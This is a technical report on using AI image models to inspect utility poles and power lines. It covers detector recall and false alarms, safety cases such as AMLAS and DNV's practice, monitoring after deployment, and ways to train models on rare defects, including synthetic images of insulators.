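| Burn pattern | Any-detector rule: recall | Any-detector rule: false-alarm rate | Weighted average: recall | Weighted average: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface scorching | 0.96 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Structural charring | 0.98 | 12% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Ash | 0.92 | 18% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Overall | 0.95 | 15% | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Switching to the weighted average raises the overall miss rate from 5 to 11 percent but gives people fewer images to review. If 100 of 10,000 photographs showed burn marks, people using the any-detector rule would review 1,580 images and find 95 with burn marks. With the weighted average, they would review only 97 images and find 89, assuming the precision stayed at 0.92, which is unlikely when burn marks are this rare.

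The any-detector rule is clearly good enough for sorting if these figures are right. Inspectors would find 95 of the 100 burn marks in the first sixth of the queue and the other five later. Filtering with the same rule would cut reviewing by 84 percent but lose those five marks, and whether that is acceptable depends on what caused them. An old scorch mark from a grass fire may be harmless, while one from current leaking across an insulator may mean that another arc will follow.

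One reason to doubt that the figures would hold in the field is that the paper does not give the number of images in its test set. A recall of 0.95 could mean that the model found 19 of 20 burn marks or 1,900 of 2,000, and with only 20 the true recall could easily be below 80 percent.

The test images also seem to have been unlike ordinary inspection photographs. For the detectors combined with the language model, the paper reports an accuracy of 0.825, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 score of 0.89. If F1 is the usual average of precision and recall for the burned images, these figures imply that about three-quarters of the test images had burn marks. On a test set like that, the any-detector rule in the table would have a precision of about 95 percent, better than the 92 percent of the weighted average, which is supposed to be more precise. The two sets of results therefore probably come from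 different images, and a reader can't tell how many false alarms the weighted average removes.

The system's correct answers come from people validating what the language model flags. If nobody also searched the images it did not flag, a burn mark it missed would count as a clean image, and the measured recall would be too high. Step five would not find that burn mark either, since it recovers only the misses that the language model is confident about. A person could fix both problems by reviewing a random sample of images that neither the detectors nor the language model flagged.

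Varanasi and Yang conclude that the system eliminates "thousands of unnecessary field service hours," but they report no measurement of hours. They also suggest that utilities could set priorities by detected threats instead of fixed calendar schedules. The system would then do much more than sort photographs, and a missed burn mark could also delay the next visit to the pole.

### What utilities do in routine inspections

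Edison claims less in its regulatory filings. In 2025 the company deployed 11 models that detect equipment or defects and began work on eight more, according to Southern California Edison's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report* (2026), which covers its wildfire mitigation plan. Together, the models deployed since 2023 can detect more than 90 classes of object and more than 30 defect conditions. Edison still calls the 2025 work pilots, which tested how well the models performed, how they fitted the existing inspection forms and whether they could support quality review.

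The company has a ten-year objective to build models into its image analysis by 2032, and it measures progress by the number of models deployed. It could do well on that measure with models that miss most defects.

The 50 activities that Southern California Edison is tracking in 2026 under its 2026 to 2028 plan include no target for models that detect equipment defects, although its announcement of the plan presents models as a way to improve inspections and quality control. The activity that covered these models in 2025 now has the target of training staff on inspection software and rolling it out. The utility's *Substantive Errata for the 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) lists equipment inspection targets through 2028, which count structures inspected and miles scanned.

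Edison's plan for trees is bolder. The company intends to start using remote sensing in ways that could reduce ground inspections along transmission lines, and it has separate activities to measure how well each method works. This is a sensible approach to filtering because the utility compares the two methods before giving one up. The tracked activities include no such comparison for equipment defects.

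Alyssa Grigoryan, Edison's manager of aerial inspections, said that the company would still need inspectors and that its models pick out deteriorated structures "so they can be inspected first." LandingAI, which sells image-analysis software, published her statement.

ComEd, which supplies electricity in northern Illinois, has built a single platform for its drone and camera images and trains its own models there. Innovate Energy Now's *Automating Grid Analytics* reports that staff have labeled more than 11,000 images to teach the models to recognize components and possible defects. That is a useful start for common equipment, but a random set of that size would contain about 11 examples of a defect that appears in one image in a thousand.

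The clearest description of filtering comes from NVIDIA's account of work with Exelon, ComEd's parent company. It lists among the potential benefits a system that filters "thousands of daily photos to a select few critical images." If people still open the other photographs later, the system is sorting rather than filtering. The account is weak evidence that Exelon has stopped looking at unflagged images, because NVIDIA sells the computing hardware and describes the benefit only as potential.

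PG&E, SDG&E and Edison have not described any routine damage inspection in which a model clears photographs without a person seeing them. A utility could be doing this without announcing it, but the public case for filtering rests on Waldo's inventory, plans for extra photographs and small trials. No utility has published the number of serious defects that a filter missed.

### Whether frequent visits make up for misses

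Supporters of filtering can reply that a miss matters less if a robot soon comes back. If a model misses 10 percent of defects on each visit, and its errors on different visits are independent, three visits leave 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of defects undetected, a rate that no inspector who comes once a year could match.

The errors are not independent if the camera cannot see the defect. Rot inside a sound-looking pole will be missing from the first photograph and from the hundredth. Let u be the share of defects that the camera can never show, and q the miss rate per visit for the rest. After n visits, the share still undetected is:

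u + (1 − u) × qⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly with more visits, but the first never changes. The table applies the formula to 1,000 defects. In every row the model misses 100 of them on the first visit, and the rows differ only in how many defects the camera can never show.

| Defects the camera can never show | Missed after 1 visit | After 2 visits | After 3 visits | After 12 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
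| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 53 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A 10 percent miss rate on a single visit is compatible with every row, so it can't be used to predict how much repeat visits will help. If half of the misses are permanent, three visits leave 50 defects undetected, 50 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. The formula also underestimates the number of missed defects, because it assumes that all visible defects are equally easy to detect. A model will probably keep missing some visible defects, such as a type of crack that was absent from its training data.

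PG&E's pilot of close-up photography between transmission towers suggests that permanent misses can be common. Regular drone inspections had recorded fewer than half of the splices the pilot found. More flights along the regular route would have photographed mostly the same places, so finding the other splices required a new flight plan.

People repeat their judgments too. PG&E had a tag open from 2021 on a badly installed clamp. Workers reassessed it in three successive years and found no change each time, and the clamp then caused an ignition. They had not missed the defect, so the case is not evidence about miss rates, but it does show that repeated assessments may not be independent.

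A utility gets more from a return visit if it changes something, such as the angle, the light or the sensor. Edison plans to scan 5,300 miles of distribution line with infrared cameras each year through 2028, and 1,000 miles of transmission line with infrared and with corona cameras, which pick up faint electrical discharges. A different sensor that caught half of the 50 hidden defects in the table's third row would achieve more than any number of repeat flights with the first camera.

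Frequent visits help find new, visible damage sooner. A defect that appears at a random time waits half an interval, on average, for the next visit, and each miss adds a whole interval. With a miss rate of m and independent errors, the average delay is the interval multiplied by ½ + m/(1 − m). An inspector who visits once a year and misses 10 percent of defects finds a new one after about seven months on average. A poor model that misses half of them, but whose robot visits every month, finds it after about six weeks. The poor model is therefore the better choice for a loosening bolt or a freshly broken insulator, and this is the best argument for filtering that doesn't require a very accurate model.

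But frequent visits multiply false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 10 percent of sound structures on each visit, monthly flights over Edison's 206,000 structures would give reviewers about 247,000 false alarms a year. Reviewing every structure once a year would be less work. The utility could ignore repeat flags on equipment that a person had already cleared, but it might then miss real damage that developed later in the same spot. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would reduce the number to about 25,000, but if the utility did this by raising the threshold, the model would miss more defects on every visit.

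## The case for a written safety argument before a model is relied on

Safety engineers would let a utility rely on a vision model only for uses that the utility's evidence supports. A detector of broken conductors might be good enough to check an inspector's work and, a year later, to sort photographs, but it might never be good enough to filter them. Before each new use, the utility would write down why it believes that use is safe and give the argument to someone with the power to reject it.

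This written argument is called a safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. No utility appears to have published one for a model that inspects grid equipment, although one could exist in an internal file or a vendor's contract. The nearest examples come from cars and railways.

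### Claims, evidence and assumptions

The main safety claim needs to name the model version, the job, the equipment and a limit, because "the detector is safe" is too vague to test. For example, a utility might claim that when version 3 filters daylight drone photographs of poles in the High Fire Threat District, no more than ten urgent defects a year go unrepaired. The utility then splits this claim into smaller ones until a person can check the evidence for each. One might be that the drone photographs every wire within ten feet of the pole, which an audit of past flights could support. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom and the assumptions beside the claims that depend on them.

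A critic of a safety argument will often find its weak point among the assumptions. For example, a utility that measures recall only on defects its inspectors found assumes that they did not overlook a whole kind of damage. If the utility writes this assumption down, someone can test it by sending a second inspector to a sample of the same poles.

A safety case for filtering needs the most evidence. Most of the work described below is measuring the miss rate for each serious kind of damage and keeping that figure valid.

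### AMLAS for a detector of broken conductors

The University of York developed AMLAS, a detailed method for building such a case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson and colleagues later illustrated its six stages with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system and reported that it produces 34 pieces of evidence.

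Safety engineers and model developers first define the scope. They describe the component, the system around it and the conditions it will work in, then state what it must achieve without mentioning any technology. For the conductor detector, the scope might be broken or frayed strands on bare wire, photographed in daylight from standard positions by one type of drone camera. It might also specify that a person reviews every flagged image and nobody views the others. Helicopter pictures and the middle of the span would be out of scope.

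In the second stage, the team turns the safety requirements into numbers. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from how many stop signs a careful human driver would miss. Their example detector must find a sign in 95 percent of video frames taken within 80 meters of it, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames. It must also cope with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden signs. A conductor detector would need a minimum recall, a false-alarm rate low enough for reviewers to keep up with, and its own list of difficult conditions, such as low sun, trees behind the wire and slight motion blur.

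Paterson and colleagues then combine their requirements into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A utility should be wary of copying this, because mean average precision summarizes performance over a range of thresholds. The utility will run the detector at only one threshold, where it could still miss too many broken conductors.

The third stage is about data. The photographs should come from the utility's own cameras and wire types, carry accurate labels, include enough broken conductors, and cover the difficult conditions. Covering the difficult conditions is the hardest requirement to meet. The stop-sign example lists six conditions with up to 1,728 combinations and calls for images of every viable one, whereas SDG&E's drone inspections found only 365 emergencies of all kinds in five years. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*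 (Walter and Hegemann, 2025) describes a less demanding option, in which every pair of conditions appears at least once. About 20 images could do that for the stop-sign list, but that is far too few to measure a miss rate.

People outside the development team have to collect and keep a separate set of photographs for the final test. In the fourth stage, learning, the developers use their own test set to choose among candidate models, and they log their decisions. For the conductor detector, an important entry would be how far they shrink each photograph before the model processes it. A strand three pixels wide in the original is less than one pixel wide after a fivefold reduction, and training can't recover the lost detail.

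In the fifth step, verification, independent testers run the chosen model on photographs the developers have never had, with extra examples of the hardest realistic cases. They might include frayed strands photographed against branches, or gradually blur the pictures until the model fails. Because hard cases are overrepresented in this set, the utility needs an ordinary random sample to estimate recall in the field.

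In the last stage, deployment, the team checks that the model still works on the equipment it will run on. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the testers repeat their tests on that computer. A utility would repeat its tests on photographs that have gone through its real upload system, in case the system compresses them and blurs the strands.

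Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers, not generative ones, so it does not readily cover the language model in Varanasi and Yang's burn-mark system. AMLAS also focuses on the model, but a defect can get lost before the model receives a picture or after it flags one. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, therefore covers the whole system.

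### From tolerable misses to a required recall

At SDG&E's rate of about one emergency per 280 poles, a utility that inspects 56,000 poles a year by drone would have about 200 urgent defects to find. The true number may be somewhat higher, because that rate counts only the defects inspectors found.

The utility first decides how many of the 200 urgent defects it can tolerate leaving in place. Say it will accept one catastrophic fire per century from this cause, and it estimates that one missed urgent defect in 1,000 leads to such a fire. It can then tolerate ten misses a year. This limit depends on the estimate. At one in 100, it would be a single miss a year, and at one in 10,000 it would be 100, or half of all urgent defects. SDG&E's fire simulations don't provide this estimate, because they give the cost of a fire that has started, not the chance that a missed defect starts one.

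The ten misses have to cover every way of losing a defect. The utility might divide them like this if it uses the model as a filter:

| Step | Urgent defects reaching it | Losses allowed | Share that must get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shows the defect | 200 | 3 | 98.5% |
| Model flags it | 197 | 4 | 98.0% |
| Reviewer confirms it | 193 | 2 | 99.0% |
| Crew repairs it in time | 191 | 1 | 99.5% |

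The model therefore needs a recall of 193 out of 197, or 98 percent. In general, if N is the number of urgent defects, T the number of tolerable misses, and c, h and r the shares that get past the camera, the human reviewer and the repair crew:

required recall = (1 − T/N) / (c × h × r)

The result depends heavily on the other three steps. If the camera misses six defects instead of three, the model may miss only one, and the required recall rises to 99.5 percent. If the camera misses eight, even a perfect model can't meet the target. For conductors, an estimate of three looks optimistic, because PG&E's close-up pilot suggests that regular drone flights miss much of the mid-span damage. The utility would have to photograph the whole span or limit its claim to wire near the pole.

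Few detectors have evidence of 98 percent recall. The burn-mark detectors had a reported recall of 95 percent under their most sensitive rule, which in this example would mean missing about ten defects, the whole allowance. To demonstrate 98 percent recall with 95 percent confidence, a model would have to detect about 150 different broken conductors without missing one.

The figure applies to defects, not photographs. If a broken strand appears in four photographs and the model's errors are independent, a model with a recall of 62 percent per photograph would flag the strand at least once 98 percent of the time. Errors on photographs of the same defect are rarely independent, so the utility should test the model on whole defects.

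The requirement drops sharply if inspectors still judge every pole. An inspector who misses 10 percent of the 197 visible defects leaves about 20. Together, the model and inspector can miss at most six, so the model has to catch 14 of the 20, or 70 percent, if the inspector accepts its correct flags. That is a much easier target than 98 percent, even if the model tends to miss the same defects as the inspector.

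### Deutsche Bahn's comparison with human inspectors

A utility could require the model to do at least as well as its inspectors instead of choosing a number of tolerable misses. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, plans to do this for a robot that drives under high-speed trains and photographs the running gear. The company wants to automate part of the visual inspection. Walter and Hegemann, who work there, describe the safety argument.

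European railway rules allow a company to justify a risk by following an established code, by comparing the new system with one already in use, or by estimating the risk directly. Deutsche Bahn found neither an adequate code nor a comparable system for the vision model. A Finnish scanner and a camera train in Switzerland support inspectors, but neither has been shown to be reliable enough to replace them. The company therefore wrote its own requirements for areas such as labeling, testing and monitoring.

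One of these is a shadow experiment, in which the robot and a worker inspect the same trains over a set period and the company compares their misses. Walter and Hegemann admit that they don't yet know how to score it. It is unclear whether a defect found only by the robot should cancel out one found only by the worker. They say this might be allowed only between functions with the same safety rating. Utilities would need a similar rule so that finding a missing sign doesn't cancel out overlooking a broken conductor.

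SDG&E has already done something close to a shadow experiment. Its models rechecked more than 65,000 inspections that people had made, so the company has two judgments for each. If it excluded photographs used in training, then had an expert settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements, it would have a better basis for a safety case than a year of new laboratory tests would provide.

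Deutsche Bahn also requires qualified maintenance staff to do the labeling from a written guide, with an "uncertain" option so they don't have to guess. An independent assessor must check the software development process. The company has not published its full argument trees or any results from the shadow experiment, so its work shows how to plan a safety case but not whether the robot would pass.

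### DNV's practice and the international standards

*Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, a recommended practice from the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, is the closest thing industry has to a ready-made framework. Its September 2023 edition is still current. AMLAS follows the development of one model, while DNV's practice starts with the whole system and the people it affects. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* reports that the practice also covers how uncertainty about a component affects claims about the system, and how strong the knowledge behind each claim is.

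DNV's approach suits inspections that several companies carry out together. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation by a DNV scientist, describes each party producing its own part of the argument, with "assurance contracts" to keep the parts consistent. A software vendor might promise 98 percent recall on photographs of a certain sharpness, and the drone contractor would then have to promise to supply photographs that sharp. DNV's practice does not cover an organization's management systems or work processes, so a utility would need a separate argument for how it grades tags and schedules repairs.

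International standards offer less. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. According to its introduction, little information exists on how to design and verify AI systems for safety functions. A companion specification, TS 22440, would contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The specification's part on examples was a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

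Whether such documents apply to inspection is also debatable, since the underlying safety standards were meant for equipment that acts directly, such as a control that stops a machine. Deutsche Bahn's safety department had the same difficulty with a railway software standard but decided to use it anyway, reasoning that an inspection system is in effect a sensor that checks the train at fixed intervals. That description fits pole inspection equally well.

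For the grid itself, IEC's *Robotics for electricity generation, transmission and distribution systems* (2026) reviews inspection robots and defect recognition, and attributes large differences in robot performance between countries to the lack of unified international standards. IEC is also drafting a standard for drones that inspect power lines and approved its move to the next draft in March 2026. That standard deals with the aircraft and its connection to the camera or other payload, so a drone could comply even if its detector missed half the broken conductors.

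DNV's *Wind turbine blade damage detection using artificial intelligence (Blade-AI)* announces a project to develop third-party validation of models that examine drone photographs of turbine blades, including agreed metrics and damage classes. Utilities have no equivalent, so the wind industry may get a more specific test before they do.

### Controls after release

A safety case applies to the model the utility tested, under the conditions of the test. DNV (2026) argues that a one-time check is therefore not enough for AI. DNV has also warned that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that would normally last three to five years. That is an exaggeration for an inspection model that doesn't learn while in use, because new photographs don't change the model. But new photographs may show that the model performs worse than the utility thought, and much about how and where it is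 used can change.

Version control comes first. For each pole, the utility should record the model version, the threshold, any image processing and the edition of the inspection manual. Otherwise, it can't tell after a failure which detector examined the photograph. Some changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It finds more defects overall but loses one kind | Recall by defect, including every known past miss |
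| New camera or flight height | Strands become thinner or blurred | The detector on damaged wire photographed with the new setup |
| New region | Unfamiliar wire, rust or background | A local sample that qualified workers have inspected |
| New inspection manual | The labels follow old rules, as with PG&E's limit on slack in down guys | Labels and recall for the affected conditions |
| Move from sorting to filtering | Nobody sees the model's misses | The whole safety case |

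Gradual change, or drift, is harder to notice. To detect it, the utility can monitor the model's scores, the share of photographs it flags and how often it abstains. If the share flagged falls from 10 percent to 6 percent, either the equipment has improved or something is wrong with the pictures or the model, and someone should find out which.

These signals don't measure how many defects the model misses, and having people review a random sample of unflagged photographs works poorly for urgent defects. In the earlier example, the model misses four a year. If people review 1 percent of the unflagged poles, they will find one of those misses every 25 years on average. If recall fell to 80 percent, the model would miss 39 a year, and reviewers would still find one only about every two and a half years. A sample of 200 poles is enough to check PG&E's connector model because risky connectors,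 unlike urgent defects, are common.

The utility could instead add photographs of known broken conductors to the images the model checks each day. If it added 20 a month and recall fell to 80 percent, the model would miss about four of them a month, compared with fewer than one normally. The photographs have to be recent, or they won't reveal a problem with a new camera. The utility could hang damaged wire in a training yard and photograph it whenever its equipment changes.

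An incident log reveals problems that these tests were not designed to find. Whenever a wire fails, or a ground crew finds a defect the drone inspection missed, someone should look up the old photographs and the model's scores. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer system whose use in clinics revealed a hazard its designers had not identified. The system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue. Similarly, an inspection model might flag a chipped insulator but miss the frayed strand beside it. The test would count the pole as a success, but a reviewer who dealt only with the insulator would leave the frayed strand in place.

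Finally, the utility needs a fallback if the detector fails a test. Full human review is the natural choice, but it works only if the utility still has enough reviewers. Nine reviewers, each examining 25 poles a day, could cover 56,000 poles a year. If a filter flagged a tenth of the poles and the utility cut its staff to match, the one remaining reviewer would need nine years to examine them all. A utility that names full review as its fallback should keep enough trained workers or contractors to carry it out, which reduces the savings from filtering.

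### Paperwork and independent challenge

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. They look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when the document is complete. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people involved in preparing the case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

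The stop-sign example shows how easily this can happen on a small scale. One requirement calls for an equal number of images of every road sign. Some wildlife warning signs are rare in the data, so the developers merge them into a single class and treat the requirement as met. That does little harm when the signs differ only in the animal shown. But a utility could merge broken strands with rust and scratches under "conductor damage" and reach its target number of images without adding any pictures of broken strands.

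There is also no good evidence yet that AMLAS makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues rely on an illustrative example and a few applications, including a wildfire alert system, and say their own evaluation is ongoing. They list as an open question how to define precise safety metrics for a model.

Another objection is delay, because defects that even a mediocre model could find stay on the poles while a utility assembles its evidence. DNV's practice also says that giving AI more authority can reduce risk where it does a job better or faster than people. This is a good argument against requiring a full safety case for a model used as a second reader, but a weak one when the model filters photographs that inspectors already review, because there it replaces an existing safeguard.

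Supporters of safety cases say independent challenge can keep them from becoming mere paperwork. For the conductor detector, an outside group would choose the verification photographs, test each type of damage separately and write the best argument it can that the utility is wrong. It would need the authority to stop the release. PG&E already has an outside safety monitor, Filsinger Energy Partners, that could do this. Firms such as DNV could do it for other utilities, but they sell assurance, and a utility that chooses and pays its own challenger can choose a lenient one. It would be safer for the regulator to appoint the challenger.

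## Can models learn defects that are rarely photographed?

A detector of broken conductors needs photographs of broken conductors, first to learn from and then for testing. Few photographs show the most urgent damage, even at a large utility. In 2025, PG&E made 266,810 aerial inspections in the High Fire Threat District, and Filsinger Energy Partners reported the tags its inspectors wrote:

| Grade | Tags | Share of inspections |
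|---|---|---|
| A | 621 | 0.2% |
| X | 2,134 | 0.8% |
| B | 3,360 | 1.3% |
| E | 59,549 | 22.3% |
| F | 469 | 0.2% |

Inspectors wrote 96 E tags for every A tag. The table counts only the defects they found, so the district may contain more urgent defects than it shows, but unrecorded defects can't be used to train a model.

Each grade also covers many kinds of damage. Across all of PG&E's aerial inspections, including those outside the district, the largest groups of A tags were leaking transformers (139), broken transformers (105) and damaged conductors (103). These made up about half of the total, and the remaining tags, roughly 360, covered every other kind of urgent damage, so some kinds probably had only a handful of examples. The safety case for a filter described earlier needed about 150 different broken conductors for testing alone. If only A-grade damage counted, PG&E would need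 almost a year and a half to collect them, with none left for training.

Rule changes can make a class even rarer. In 2024, PG&E changed the grade for fuses with low liquid from B to E. The find rate for B tags on damaged cutouts then fell from 0.77 percent that year to 0.09 percent in 2025. A model trained to predict grades using data from both years would receive conflicting labels for the same kind of fuse unless someone regraded the old photographs.

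A utility can get more examples by ignoring the grade at first. PG&E's aerial inspections produced 551 X tags, 582 B tags and 7,566 E tags for damaged conductors, in addition to the 103 A tags. A model that detects any conductor damage could learn from all of these, about 8,800 tags, and a person or a second model could grade what it found. But A tags would make up only 1.2 percent of those examples, so the utility would have to measure recall on them separately. Combining grades also doesn't help with urgent conditions that have no common, milder form.

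### Why ordinary training neglects rare defects

During training, a program works through the photographs in small batches, adjusting the model to reduce its average loss on each batch. Loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. For one photograph, it is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

Suppose one photograph in 500 shows a broken conductor, and each batch contains 32 photographs. About 94 percent of batches will contain no broken conductor and will push the model toward classifying conductors as sound. Misclassifying one of the rare photographs produces a large loss, but if there are only 20 of them, the model can reduce that loss by memorizing them without learning what broken strands look like in general.

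Rarity also lowers the scores that a model gives to defects it has learned to recognize well. Suppose a pattern of loose strands is 100 times as common in photographs of broken conductors as in photographs of sound ones. If one photograph in 500 shows a broken conductor, a photograph with that pattern has only a 17 percent chance of showing one. A score of 0.17 would be correct, but a threshold of 0.5 would discard the photograph. The utility can fix this problem without retraining by lowering the threshold, though this will also produce more false alarms.

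*Advancing Deep Learning for Automatic Autonomous Vision-based Power Line Inspection* (Nguyen, 2019) lists class imbalance and previously unseen defects among six main challenges for the field. The usual remedies for a shortage of defect photographs either give the rare ones more influence in training or reduce the number the model needs.

### Giving rare photographs more influence

Resampling changes how often each class appears in training. Oversampling repeats photographs of defects, which makes them easier to memorize. Undersampling discards photographs of sound equipment, so the training data covers less of its normal variety and the model may raise more false alarms. Engineers often flip, rotate or brighten the repeated photographs. This helps a model handle new angles and light, but the photographs still show the same defects.

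Resampling also distorts the model's probabilities, because the model learns that defects are much more common than they are. If π is the prevalence in the field and s is the share of defects in the resampled training set, the correction is:

real odds = model's odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

Suppose half the photographs in the training set show defects, but only 0.2 percent of photographs in the field do, and the model gives a photograph a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 0.002/0.998 corrects for the lower prevalence and gives odds of 0.018, or a probability of about 1.8 percent. Someone who read the score as a probability would expect nine out of ten such flags to be right, when fewer than one in 50 would be.

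The distortion does little harm when sorting photographs, because correcting it doesn't change their order. It matters when a utility sets a threshold or estimates how many defects remain. The correction also depends on how common defects are, and a utility usually knows only how often it finds them. If defects were twice as common as the find rate suggested, the real probability in the example would be about 3.5 percent.

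A class-weighted loss has much the same effect without repeating photographs. The program multiplies the loss for each defective example by a fixed weight, such as 499 when one photograph in 500 shows a defect. The model's probabilities then need the same kind of correction. Labeling errors also become more harmful, because one intact conductor labeled as broken has as much influence as 499 correctly labeled intact ones. PG&E's review teams have cancelled many of its tags, so the tags would need checking before being used this way.

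Focal loss gives more influence to whatever the model currently finds difficult:

focal loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × log p

Here α is an optional class weight, and γ controls how strongly the formula plays down easy examples. With α at 1, γ at 2 and natural logarithms, an easy and a hard photograph compare as follows:

| | Easy: p = 0.95 | Hard: p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.051 | 2.30 |
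| Weight, (1 − p)² | 0.0025 | 0.81 |
| Focal loss | 0.00013 | 1.87 |

The hard photograph counts about 45 times as much as the easy one under the ordinary loss, and about 14,500 times as much under focal loss. Thousands of easy pictures of undamaged wire therefore no longer outweigh a few pictures of broken strands. However, photographs that are mislabeled or too blurred to judge also count as hard, so focal loss can push a model to fit mistakes. The model's scores also stop matching real probabilities, so the utility has to recalibrate them.

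### Learning from a few examples, or only from sound parts

Few-shot learning starts with a model that has learned general visual features from a large collection of other pictures. In one version, the model turns each picture into a list of numbers and averages the lists for a few examples of each class. It then assigns a new photograph to the class with the nearest average. Nguyen proposed an improved version of this method for unseen power line defects, but tested it only on miniImageNet, a standard collection of everyday pictures.

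Models now need far fewer examples. Megahed and Chen (2026), in *Beyond CLIP*, note that earlier methods had reduced the number from thousands to between 50 and 100 images per class. They tested two newer models with as few as two reference images per class in five manufacturing cases, and added a step to calibrate the defect probabilities. However, factories can control the camera and lighting, while drones work in changing light against trees and sky.

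*A Comprehensive Survey of Challenges and Opportunities of Few-Shot Learning* (2025) points out that training sets with only a few examples do not cover the variation within a class well. For example, five photographs of strands burned by an arc give a model little information about how strands frayed by years of wind look.

Anomaly detection needs no photographs of defects for training. The model learns how undamaged insulators normally vary and gives a high score to anything outside that range. The score doesn't identify the type of damage or show whether it matters, so an unfamiliar brand of insulator may score as high as a crack. Anomaly detection also tends to need a separate model for each type of part, and the false alarms from all of them add up on each pole.

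### What the public InsPLAD data contain

Researchers can compare some of these methods on the public data set *InsPLAD* (Vieira e Silva, Felix and colleagues, 2023). It contains 10,607 drone images of 226 towers on one 500-kilovolt line in northeastern Brazil, with 17 types of component marked. Five of these types had enough defects for a test. The 402 defective examples from those five types show rust on four types of metal part, missing caps on glass insulators, and birds' nests.

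The released files contain more. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, built a benchmark from them and counted 26,825 crops (pictures cut down to one component) in the anomaly-detection part, 695 of them anomalous. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for InsPLAD* counts 27,620 crops in the same part, so researchers comparing results should check that they used the same version. By the first count, 2.6 percent of the crops are anomalous, about 11 times PG&E's rate of A tags per structure, even though most of the Brazilian defects are rust.

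Vieira e Silva and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on a version of the dataset with ten times as many defective examples, produced through augmentation. The best classifier reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.954, where balanced accuracy is the mean of recall on sound parts and recall on defective parts. They also trained anomaly detectors on sound parts alone. The best detector gave a randomly chosen defective part a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound part about 90.5 percent of the time.

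Both methods performed worst on the only broken component in the set, the glass insulator with missing caps. The best classifier's balanced accuracy fell to 0.866 on it, and no anomaly detector ranked the pairs correctly more than 84 percent of the time. In one test photograph, the classifier labeled an insulator as sound even though an ordinary person could have seen that three of its caps were missing. The classifier's test set had only 30 defective insulators, so these scores are rough, but they suggest that good results on rust do not carry over to breakage.

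InsPLAD also provides a rough check on focal loss, because one of the seven component detectors it tested was RetinaNet, the model focal loss was introduced with. RetinaNet's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.953 for polymer insulators, which had 2,389 training examples, and 0.226 for the large shackles of glass insulators, which had 110. An older detector without focal loss scored 0.320 on the same shackles. The detectors differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that focal loss does harm, but it did not make up for the shortage of examples.

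For a utility like PG&E, InsPLAD's main gap is in the kinds of damage it covers. Conductors and transformers are not among its 17 components, so it has no examples of the three most common kinds of A tag. The labels do not grade severity, all the hardware belongs to one company, and the license forbids commercial use. Another public set, CPLID, has 248 images of defective insulators, made by pasting cut-out insulators onto different backgrounds. *MIAD* (2022) criticizes that set for having too few genuine defects. Utilities hold far more photographs of real damage, but most keep them private.

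### Generating pictures of broken insulators

When real photographs are scarce, an image generator can produce artificial ones. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection*, tested this on ceramic insulators with two kinds of damage. Shell damage is a chip or crack at the rim, and glaze damage is a discolored patch left by an electrical arc.

They began with a public set of drone photographs and kept all views of the same insulator together, so that none appeared in both training and testing. The full training set had 1,072 images. To imitate a utility with little data, they used about a tenth of it, 52 images of each kind of damage. Their method had five steps:

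1. The program picks two real photographs with the same kind of damage.
2. Gemini 3 Pro Image, a general image generator from Google, creates a new picture based on both, following a written description of the damage. It varies the color, background, angle and light.
3. A person accepts or rejects the picture, which takes about ten seconds.
4. A standard image network converts the accepted pictures into lists of numbers. The program keeps the 156 of each kind that are closest to the average of the real photographs.
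5. A small classifier trains on the 104 real photographs and the 312 selected synthetic ones.

The generator made 856 pictures for $116, and the reviewer rejected only 24. Wang and Wang then tested each approach on 308 real photographs. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Approach | F1 |
|---|---|
| CLIP, a general image-and-text model, with no training on insulators | 0.429 |
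| 104 real photographs with random alterations | 0.578 |
| 104 real photographs | 0.615 |
| Same, plus pictures from a generator fine-tuned on them | 0.622 |
| Same, plus 312 selected synthetic pictures | 0.739 |
| All 1,072 real photographs | 0.771 |

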